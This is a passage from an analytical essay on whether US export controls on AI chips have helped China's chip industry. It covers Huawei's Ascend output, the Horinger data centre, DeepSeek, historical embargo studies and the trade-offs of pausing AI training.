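| November 2026 | Overseas data centres need licences to serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

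ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) gives the dates of the H200 decisions, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) covers most of the earlier rules. Some of the loosening came from bargaining. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would restart shipments of critical materials only if Nvidia's sales resumed. So a country under export controls can sometimes force them to be partly loosened.

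The newest rule covers renting chips remotely. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally train a model on restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia, because the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the new rule was meant to close that route (BIS, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

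A government can also lift one export control and keep another. Huang's argument is about bans on finished chips, which help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor and giving them customers. Bans on chipmaking tools and memory hurt them by taking away what they need to serve those customers.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, designs the Ascend, China's leading AI chip. Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will provide about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The full Epoch AI report behind that estimate puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million chips. It estimates that Huawei's output can do as much arithmetic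 as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million.

Huawei's newer chips are hard to make because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. With older machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which causes more defects. Even so, its *yield*, the share of chips that work, had risen from 20% to 40% for Huawei's Ascend chips by early 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Rhodium Group cites. Huang warns about this kind of learning. But SMIC's best process still fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses for its latest chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030.

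Memory is currently a bigger problem than yield. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor, and before the controls Huawei got all of it from South Korea. Epoch AI's breakdown of this year's production shows how much still depends on foreign supplies:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
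| Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in during 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, and most of that comes from a stockpile that will probably run out this year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative. Many of the processors in last year's best Ascend were also foreign. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of silicon wafers from TSMC through another company. Much of the growth in "Chinese" chips since 2024 is therefore stronger evidence of Chinese companies' skill at getting around controls than of how quickly they learned to do without imports.

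Chips with Chinese HBM amount to only about 120,000 H100-equivalents this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make nearly a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM by 2028. That eightfold increase in two years would do little more than replace the stockpile and the chips with slower memory. By then Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year, and Huawei's share would drop from just under 4% to about 1%.

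That estimate leaves out smuggling and slower memory, so the real figure will probably be higher. In a deliberately implausible Epoch AI scenario, where Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, Huawei's 2028 output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

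Huawei does better by some other measures. If its newest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model is generating an answer. Huang's fear of Chinese competition abroad is therefore most plausible for cheap chips that run trained models. But Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, so in September 2026 it shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

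Some of Huawei's engineering looks like a direct reaction to the controls. Since it can't print smaller transistors, it plans to stack two layers of them, and the controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. But the first Ascend chip with stacked layers is due in 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser layers in 2028. The controls seem to have changed what Huawei works on without helping it gain on Nvidia.

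### What satellites show at Horinger

Chinese developers can import chips or rent them abroad, so the computing power available to them doesn't depend only on China's chip production. One way to measure that computing power is to look at data centres. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the buildings could use, and worked out how many chips that would support.

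Three of the four buildings designed for AI were already running. Cottier and Bye estimate that these buildings hold about 105,000 of last year's best Ascend chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Horinger is probably among the largest in China, because a broad search found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

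Nobody has counted the chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred which models are there from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Their 90% range for the site's computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much.

The site has also grown slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open this December and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the site's total to 141,000 H100-equivalents. China has plenty of electricity and can put up buildings quickly, so a shortage of good chips is a likely reason for the small total.

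Parrack put the ratio for the two countries as a whole at about nine to one in America's favour, and Anthropic cites a study forecasting roughly eleven to one if the US tightens its controls. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, another American company, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

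Imports could change the balance faster than Huawei can. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If an H200 sells for about $30,000, those sales amount to 80,000 chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three months of legal sales may have supplied as much computing capacity as everything running at Horinger.

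Larger sales would matter much more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that if the US exported three million H200s in 2026, China would get more computing power from them than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Selling chips, as Huang proposes, might slow down Chinese chipmakers a little in the long run, but it would speed up Chinese AI right away.

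### Models that are only months behind

The gap is much smaller in AI models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two sides layer by layer and rates the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but at parity with China in models. Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months.

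Having a ninth of the computing power puts a developer only months behind when everyone's effective compute is growing so fast. If it grows tenfold a year, as Forethought estimates, a developer with a ninth of the compute and equally good methods would be about 11 months behind. At the faster rate derived from Epoch AI's figures, 52-fold a year, the lag would be about 7 months. People often take the small gap as proof that scarcity has made Chinese developers unusually inventive, but Chinese models are roughly as far behind as their chips would predict, or slightly less.

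The calculation assumes that Chinese developers' methods are as good as the Americans', and some of those methods came from American developers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of *distillation attacks*, in which they open thousands of fake accounts with an American developer, collect its model's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic is one of the companies affected, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint. If Chinese developers had to work everything out themselves, they would probably be further behind.

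Chinese companies also use more American chips than the law is meant to allow. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips while renting out computing power to Chinese customers.

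Good Chinese models don't show that the controls backfired if American chips helped to train them. But Anthropic's position is hard to test, because the company attributes any Chinese weakness to the controls and any Chinese strength to loopholes.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the most popular example of a company that scarcity made better. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek charged developers about 4% of OpenAI's price.

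DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was an H100 with slower connections to other chips, which Nvidia designed to keep selling in China after October 2022. It was legal to export for a year. Rhodium Group notes that estimates of DeepSeek's total chip holdings vary widely, and some include banned H100s. DeepSeek therefore made its breakthrough while export controls were still loose, using American chips only slightly worse than the best.

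V3's efficiency gains were real. The model uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for each piece of text, does much of its arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster, and stores what it has already read in compressed form. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while they waited for data from other chips. Only this last improvement clearly addressed the H800's particular weakness. The others save money on any chip, so American companies also had good reasons to look for them.

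We can't tell how much of the price difference between R1 and o1 came from better engineering. R1 was 25 times cheaper, while the price trend that Gundlach and colleagues found would explain only about a twofold drop over four months. But a price includes a profit margin, and OpenAI had no competitor for o1 when it set its price, so some of the difference may have been OpenAI's margin.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. The chip shortage may still have made its researchers more inventive, because a company can be held back overall and still find efficiencies it wouldn't otherwise have looked for. With ten times as many chips, DeepSeek might have cared less about using each one efficiently, but it could also have run many more experiments.

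DeepSeek struggled to replace Nvidia's chips when it tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis reports that the attempt delayed the model and that DeepSeek still used Western chips to produce most of its output. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

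DeepSeek still plans to use Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the project who say the company plans to install at least 160,000 of the newest Ascend chips at a data centre there. That is half the number of these chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Together they would provide about as much computing power as everything now running at Horinger.

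An order like this could start the cycle that Huang fears. When developers do demanding work on Ascend chips, they find faults in Huawei's software. Huawei can then fix them and design its next chips around what the developers need, which attracts more developers. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way, and Chinese companies may share more with Huawei than American ones do with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks the cycle has barely started, because Huawei's software is still years behind and Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can.

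Chinese chips show some signs of progress. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion adjustable numbers on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

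If scarcity did cause some of DeepSeek's discoveries, the United States benefited as well. DeepSeek published its methods, and a company with more chips can use them to train a better model. Rhodium Group expected American developers to do this without cutting their computing budgets. The controls could then have sped up AI worldwide without helping China catch up. That would be a bad result for people who want to slow AI down, but it isn't the one Huang warns about.

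### Would it have happened anyway?

Showing that the controls helped China requires comparing today's China with a hypothetical China that could have bought any chip it wanted. Trends before the general controls began in October 2022 are a poor substitute for that comparison. Huawei released the first version of its software for Ascend chips in 2018. The United States restricted Huawei itself in 2019, so the company began looking for substitutes well before the general controls. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the memory bandwidth of Chinese AI chips (the speed at which they move data to and from memory) has grown by about 24% a year since 2017.

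Stockpiling also distorts the trend. The press reported the planned restrictions on memory six months before they took effect, and Chinese firms used the time to buy more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. This raised Chinese output in 2025, and it will make the next year or two look worse than they should, when Huawei has to manage without the stockpile.

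Beijing might also have closed the market to Nvidia eventually. SemiAnalysis compares this to the 2010s, when China kept Google out and Chinese internet companies grew while protected from foreign competition. If Beijing would have reserved part of the market for Huawei anyway, the American controls only made that happen sooner. Huang's argument holds only if China would have kept depending on Nvidia for as long as Nvidia could sell there.

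Loosening the controls tests that, because demand for Huawei's chips should fall when Nvidia's become available. The US began reviewing H200 licences case by case in January 2026, and Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth by the autumn. In September, during the same quarter, news came out of DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Ascends, and Huawei still had more Chinese orders than it could fill, so legal competition had not taken away its customers. The test was short, and buyers may have expected the sales to stop again, as they soon did. If so, they stayed with Huawei because they feared being cut off, and a few more licences won't change that. After four years of changing rules, it would take a long time to convince a Chinese company that its supply was safe.

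Another test is whether Chinese chips start to improve faster than they did before. Huawei plans to raise the memory bandwidth of its best chip from 4 terabytes a second in late 2026 to 14.4 in late 2028, or about 90% a year. At the old trend of 24% a year, it would reach only about 6. If Huawei succeeds, the cause might still be the worldwide AI boom, since Nvidia is raising its own bandwidth from 8 to 22 terabytes a second in a single generation. A speedup would point to the controls only if it happened in China and not among unrestricted companies.

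For models, the best evidence would be a Chinese developer reaching a new level of capability with less computing power than its American rivals needed. Matching an existing model with less computing power is weak evidence, because the follower can learn from the leader. So far, R1 and its successors have mostly matched existing models.

Overshoot is most plausible in memory. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be buying Korean HBM, which was better and available, and CXMT would have had much less reason to expand production so quickly. The same may be true of SMIC's work on AI chips, because Huawei could have used TSMC openly. The controls have probably led China to make more of its own memory and AI chips than it would have otherwise.

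I don't see that export controls have left Chinese companies with more AI chips or better models than they would have had otherwise. Without the controls, China could have bought Nvidia's best chips and made better versions of Huawei's Ascend chips in Taiwan. Even with the fastest growth that Epoch AI considers, Huawei won't make up for that loss before 2030. Chinese developers say they are short of computing power, and their models trail by about as much as would be expected from that shortage.

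The evidence should improve in 2027, when Huawei will have used up its foreign memory and the new rule will make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent restricted chips abroad. If Chinese models are still only months behind, it will be much harder to attribute their success to loopholes.

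## Whether embargoes and shortages speed up substitutes

It may take years to learn how China's chip industry responds to export controls, but economists have measured how people responded to older embargoes and shortages. Most studies find that people who lost access to foreign goods invented more. There is much less evidence that they ended up ahead of where they would have been with normal trade.

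### When a shortage makes invention pay

In 1932, the British economist John Hicks argued that when an input to production becomes relatively expensive, people have a reason to invent ways of using less of it. Economists call this *induced innovation*. In 2002, Daron Acemoglu's theory of *directed technical change* added an opposing incentive, which is that few people will buy machines designed to work with a scarce input.

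Which motive is stronger depends on how easily firms can replace the scarce input. Suppose an industry combines a scarce input Z with another input L. For a given state of technology, the value of a 1% improvement in the use of Z, relative to a 1% improvement in the use of L, is proportional to:

(Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5, firms can't do much with one input without the other, and halving the supply of Z doubles the relative value of using Z better. If σ is 2, firms can switch fairly easily, and halving the supply lowers that value by about 29%, so inventors do better to work on whatever people are using instead. Hanlon (2013), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, says one of the theory's two main predictions is that when inputs are good enough substitutes,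 invention favours the ones that have become more abundant.

The formula shows only which inventions are most profitable. A shortage also makes an industry poorer, which leaves less money for research, so the total amount of invention may fall. *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation* (2024) studies cholera epidemics in nineteenth-century France, which killed many people in some areas and few in others. It reports that more deaths led to more new technology in agriculture in the short run, but to less in the rest of the economy.

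Economists disagree about whether AI researchers can make up for missing chips. If they can't, a chip shortage does the most damage to their research, but the theory implies that it also gives them the strongest reason to look for methods that need fewer chips.

### Cotton in two wars

An embargo can also help producers simply by removing foreign competitors. The Napoleonic Wars of 1803–1815 did this for French cotton spinners by disrupting trade with Britain, where factories already spun cotton with machines that France had been slower to adopt.

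The war protected some regions of the French Empire from British competition more than others, for reasons unrelated to their own industry. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions added more mechanised spinning capacity. According to an early summary of the research in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, firms in regions with more postwar capacity were more productive 30 years later, and French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after the war. Juhász (2014) also found that in 1850, France and Belgium still had larger spinning industries than continental countries that had not been protected.

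This is the best historical evidence for overshoot, because the protected regions stayed ahead long after the protection ended. But they were ahead of other regions of the empire, not of Britain. A comparison between regions also can't show that France as a whole gained from the war, since investment may have moved from exposed regions to protected ones. And the regions with more spinning capacity had higher industrial output per person only until the second half of the century.

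Juhász warns against using the result to defend protection today. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that the argument for protecting young industries works only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily. A country may therefore be able to catch up without protection. Chinese chipmakers are closer to the French spinners' position than most modern industries are, because they are behind the frontier and export controls are meant to stop technology and people from reaching them.

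The American Civil War of 1861–1865 cut off much of Britain's cotton supply from the southern states, and British mills had to use lower-quality cotton from India. Hanlon's 2014 draft shows that this led inventors to develop technology suited to Indian cotton.

Hanlon tested the theory by comparing the prices of the two kinds of cotton. Indian cotton had become more plentiful relative to American cotton, which on its own should have lowered its relative price. But as the new technology spread, that price returned to its pre-war level, according to the abstract quoted by Bellemare (2015). Indian cotton had become more useful, so mills were willing to pay more for it. This fits Acemoglu's prediction for inputs that can replace each other.

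The British mills therefore got better at using an inferior substitute, which made up for part of their loss. The price comparison doesn't show that they made more or better cloth than they would have with American cotton. Chinese engineers who adapt their software to weaker chips are in much the same position.

### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, lasers and many other products. In 2009, China mined 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010, it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and in September it stopped shipments to Japan during a diplomatic dispute. World prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years, until China lost a case at the World Trade Organization and removed the quotas.

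In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues ranked manufacturing industries by how much they depended on rare earths and how hard the metals were to replace. They counted patents for ways to use rare earths more efficiently or avoid them. Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had about 7.4% more of these patents after the restrictions began. In China, where the metals were still plentiful, there was no clear increase. One Korean company redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets and mentioned the price rise in its patent application.

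Outside China, exports also grew faster in the more exposed industries, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of extra exposure. That adds up to about 3% more exports by 2018. Productivity grew faster too. The effect on exports was especially large in Japan, but in the United States it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some industries therefore seem to have ended up ahead, though only relative to less exposed industries in the same country. Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade to estimate the effect on whole countries. In the model, the restrictions would have caused considerable losses outside China if technology had stayed the same, but the new technology almost eliminated those losses, although China still gained slightly. The rest of the world's catch-up share in the model was just below 1.

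This recovery came from the companies that used rare earths, not from new suppliers. The main American mine reopened, but its owner soon went bankrupt, and a new processing plant in Malaysia took years to start. Mining and processing remained dependent on China, which still does about 90% of the world's processing. The surge in patents ended after 2015, when supplies were back to normal. China restricted some of the metals again in April 2025.

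The oil shocks of the 1970s may have had a similar effect. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes suggestive evidence that the American economy became less dependent on oil after the price jumped. The price rose about 300% in 1974, a much smaller increase than for rare earths, but oil was a far larger expense.

A shortage leaves a company less money to look for a substitute when the scarce input is a large share of its costs. A carmaker can pay ten times as much for the rare earths in its magnets and still sell cars, so it still has money to spend on finding a substitute. Chips are one of an AI developer's largest costs, so a comparable rise in their price would use up much of the money it needed for research.

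### Chinese firms under American controls

The best study of export controls on China is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examines a US rule from June 2007. The rule required American exporters to get licences for certain products with civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese military would use them. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported products on the final list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

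The firms that lost access to these products imported 89.5% less of them from the United States and 55.4% less from all countries combined, so suppliers elsewhere made up for only part of the loss. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications related to the controlled products grew the most, by 65.1%, but unrelated ones also grew, by 41.6%, so the firms were doing more than copying what they could no longer buy.

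Chinese suppliers of the controlled products reacted even more strongly. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, but from almost nothing. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm a year, or about one extra application a year for every 14 firms. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from tax invoices issued in 2014, seven years after the rule, so the sample may favour firms that had already succeeded.

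The importing firms did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% compared with the other group. The increase in research spending was also no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues compared more closely matched firms, and several patent results weakened under another method that used a smaller sample. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the inventions raised productivity substantially.

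The United States now relies more on its *Entity List*, which names particular organisations. Suppliers need a licence to sell a company on the list almost any product that falls under American export rules, and officials normally refuse. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 companies on the list with similar companies that were not. Being listed reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Revenue and employment losses were still growing after five years, although the companies showed no sign of becoming insolvent.

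The true loss could be larger than these estimates, because the sample includes only companies that kept reporting for at least three years after they were listed, which leaves out any that closed quickly. It could also be smaller, because some companies may have moved business to new firms that the data don't connect to them. All three researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and they call the list a valuable tool.

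Researchers disagree about how listing affects invention. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers that found more patents and research spending at listed companies. But *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found that listed companies applied for fewer patents and that other inventors cited those patents less often, mainly because the companies lost American research partners. Companies that already had many patents were less affected.

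Part of the difference between the 2007 rule and the Entity List is probably how much each took away from companies. The 2007 rule removed some products but left companies with nearly all their sales and most of their foreign contacts. A listed company may lose half its revenue and its American colleagues. Scarcity gives companies a reason to invent in both cases, but a listed company has less money and fewer contacts to help it do so.

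The studies agree more about the firms that supply the sanctioned companies. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) found that sanctioned companies and their customers became less profitable and less inventive, while upstream firms became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patents in upstream fields, and Liu and colleagues found the strongest reaction among domestic suppliers. In AI, this would mean Chinese makers of memory and chipmaking tools gain from the controls while AI developers lose. So far, the evidence from China's chip industry fits that pattern.

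### What the controls cost American suppliers

A restraint can also slow the country that imposes it. In *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed American companies whose Chinese customers appeared on export-control lists. The American companies' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to the market, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent them less.

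Over the next three years, these suppliers didn't find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. They also ended more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on any list, and started fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared their products would reach a listed company indirectly. Chinese suppliers therefore got a larger protected market than the rules alone would have given them.

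The listed companies first looked for other sellers. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the American rules didn't cover. For example, they bought more chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales several years later. Buying from another seller is usually faster than inventing a substitute, so controls that other countries don't join may produce less innovation, but only because they are easier to avoid.

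The American losses are a cost of the controls, but they don't show that American technology fell behind. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending, and the worldwide AI boom has since given chip companies more orders than they can fill.

### More patents or better products

Many of these studies measure innovation by counting patents, which doesn't show whether a substitute is as good as the import it replaces. If a Chinese company invents a way to make a part that it used to buy from Texas, it can get a patent even if its part is worse and costs more. To test whether the inventions were new, Liu and colleagues checked that the number of granted patents also rose, since Chinese law doesn't allow patents on technology that is already public. The rise suggests that the inventions were new, but not that they were better than the imports.

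Han and colleagues used how often Chinese and American patents cite each other to measure how separate the two countries' technologies were in each sector. Chinese firms in the more separate sectors applied for more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value, which Han and colleagues describe as reinventing the wheel. American firms showed little effect. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, a summary of the same research, adds that China tends to depend more on American technology a few years after a field becomes more separate. If so, some of the independence that a shortage creates is temporary.

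Long-run trends can also mislead when they began before the controls. According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), Chinese research made up 1% of the science behind Chinese patents in 2000 and 26% in 2025. It overtook the American share in 2021, the year before the general chip controls began. The controls therefore didn't start the increase, though the increase may have made China better able to react to them.

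AI itself is even harder to measure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a test based on how often programmers copied AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy announcements. One was the October 2022 export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, so that release, rather than the controls, could explain any surge of interest that autumn.

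The French cotton and rare-earth studies are stronger on this point because they also measure productivity and sales. They are the two cases with some evidence that the restricted side did more than replace what it had lost.

### What made the reaction strong

| Case | What people lost | What they could build on | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton spinning | British competition | British machines | 12 years | Protected regions stayed ahead of others for decades |
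| British cotton mills | American cotton | Indian cotton | 4 years | The substitute became more useful |
| Users of rare earths | Cheap metals from China | Some known substitutes, often worse | About 5 years | Countries nearly recovered, and some industries gained |
| China under the 2007 rule | Some American products | Foreign products and domestic suppliers | Permanent rule | More research, but slightly lower sales |
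| Listed Chinese companies | Almost all controlled American products | Chinese and other foreign suppliers | Usually permanent | Much smaller companies, with gains upstream |

A protected market seems to have helped most when producers could copy something that already worked. French spinners had new customers and knew from British factories that machine spinning was possible. Prospective rare earth miners also knew how to do the work, since the United States had been a major producer until the 1980s. But their protection depended on high prices, and cheap supplies returned when China lifted its restrictions.

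Existing skills also mattered. Under the 2007 rule, firms that already held patents increased their patenting more than firms that didn't, and Cao and colleagues found that experienced inventors lost less after listing. But firms didn't need an existing research department. Liu and colleagues found similar increases in research and patenting at firms that had spent nothing on research before 2007.

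Companies also react more when they expect a shortage to last or come back. Alfaro and colleagues think this explains why manufacturers invested so much in avoiding rare earths even though the restrictions turned out to be temporary. Lifting export controls may therefore not undo the reaction. A government that keeps tightening and loosening its controls could give foreign companies nearly as much reason to find substitutes as a permanent ban would, while still letting them buy some of what they need.

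The evidence that state money helps is fairly weak. Private firms drove the reaction to the 2007 rule, although the study included too few state-owned firms to support firm conclusions about them. Han and colleagues also studied China's Strategic Emerging Industries programme, which supports selected sectors. Firms in those sectors had better cash flow and higher valuations, but no measurable improvement in productivity or the quality of their innovation. Subsidies may still matter in chipmaking, where a new factory can cost more than a private company could raise while its products are uncompetitive.

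China's chip industry has most of the advantages seen in these cases, including a large home market, foreign designs to learn from, many engineers and good reason to think the restrictions will continue. But it lacks access to the best chipmaking tools. China is therefore likely to react strongly, but it could take a long time to produce chips as good as the ones it can't buy.

Unlike an embargo, a worldwide cap on AI training would give nobody a protected market, and no developer would be further ahead for others to copy. The cap would still make efficient algorithms more valuable, as the price rise did for methods that saved rare earths. But even after rare earth prices had risen at least tenfold, an industry much more exposed to the rise produced only about 7% more of the relevant patents than an average one. AI companies already work hard to save computing power, so a cap would probably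 redirect some of their research without making algorithms improve faster than they would have otherwise. If so, the reaction would shorten the delay, but AI would not end up more advanced than it would have been without the cap.

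## Whether a late surge is more dangerous than steady progress

A worldwide cap on AI training would probably delay powerful AI. Some critics think a cap would still be more dangerous than steady progress, because the last stretch before powerful AI would go by too fast.

The main worry is that a surge leaves less time to study models that are nearly dangerous, which are probably the best guide to dangerous ones. Governments would also have less time to react. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to producing most of the code at the leading AI companies. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law can respond once during a year of progress, but if the same progress takes four months, it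 will be over before the law passes.

A pause can also bring more developers close to the front. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would shorten these times to one and two years. A pause might slow algorithmic research, but help from AI might speed it up again.

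However, a delay gives people more time to write rules, protect models from theft and study existing AI before the danger begins. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet keep a determined state from stealing their models, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. If they slowed down and improved their security first, their lead could be larger when it mattered most.

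### Where the dangerous stretch lies

In the earlier example, a two-year pause was followed by six months at three times normal speed, and developers ended up one year behind. During the surge they covered a year and a half of normal progress. Now suppose there is a dangerous stretch, a range of capability in which mistakes could be catastrophic, and that AI would take 12 months to pass through it at normal speed. The effect of the pause depends on where that stretch begins:

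| When the stretch would begin without a pause | Its length with the pause | How much later it begins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months before the start of the pause | 32 months, 24 of them paused | no later |
| 3 months after the start | 4 months | 22 months |
| 12 months after | 8 months | 16 months |
| 18 months after, or more | 12 months | 12 months |

The critics are describing the second row, where the whole stretch falls inside the surge and people have only a third of the usual time to deal with it, a loss of eight months. But they also gain 22 months before the stretch begins, so the pause is worse for them only if a month inside the stretch is worth more than about 2.75 months before it.

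If the period when models are nearly dangerous comes after the surge, it lasts as long as it would have without a pause but starts a year later. A pause that begins during that period gives people the most time with nearly dangerous models, but spies also have two years to steal them.

Nobody knows which row applies. If the dangerous stretch is equally likely to begin at any time in the next five years of normal progress, the pause shortens it by 1.6 months on average and postpones its start by about 14 months. If it will certainly begin within the next 18 months, the pause shortens it by 5.3 months on average and postpones its start by 18. So people who expect dangerous AI soon have more reason to fear the surge, but they also gain more from the delay. AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, so even forecasters in one group could disagree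 about whether a surge would overlap with the dangerous stretch.

### A side effect larger than the main effect

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published in 2024, objects that critics of a pause let a second-order effect outweigh the first-order one. The first-order effect is that AI arrives later, and the second-order effect is the surge. A second-order effect can be larger, but the essay argues that we should assume it isn't until somebody has worked through the details.

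The essay compares two paths. In the first, AI gains one point of capability in each of ten steps. In the second, it stays at zero for nine steps and gains all ten points in the last. Which path is more dangerous depends on the level at which AI becomes dangerous. If that level is ten points, the second path looks worse because it leaves almost no time to study powerful models. If it is two points, steady progress reaches it after two steps, while the paused path reaches it only during the tenth.

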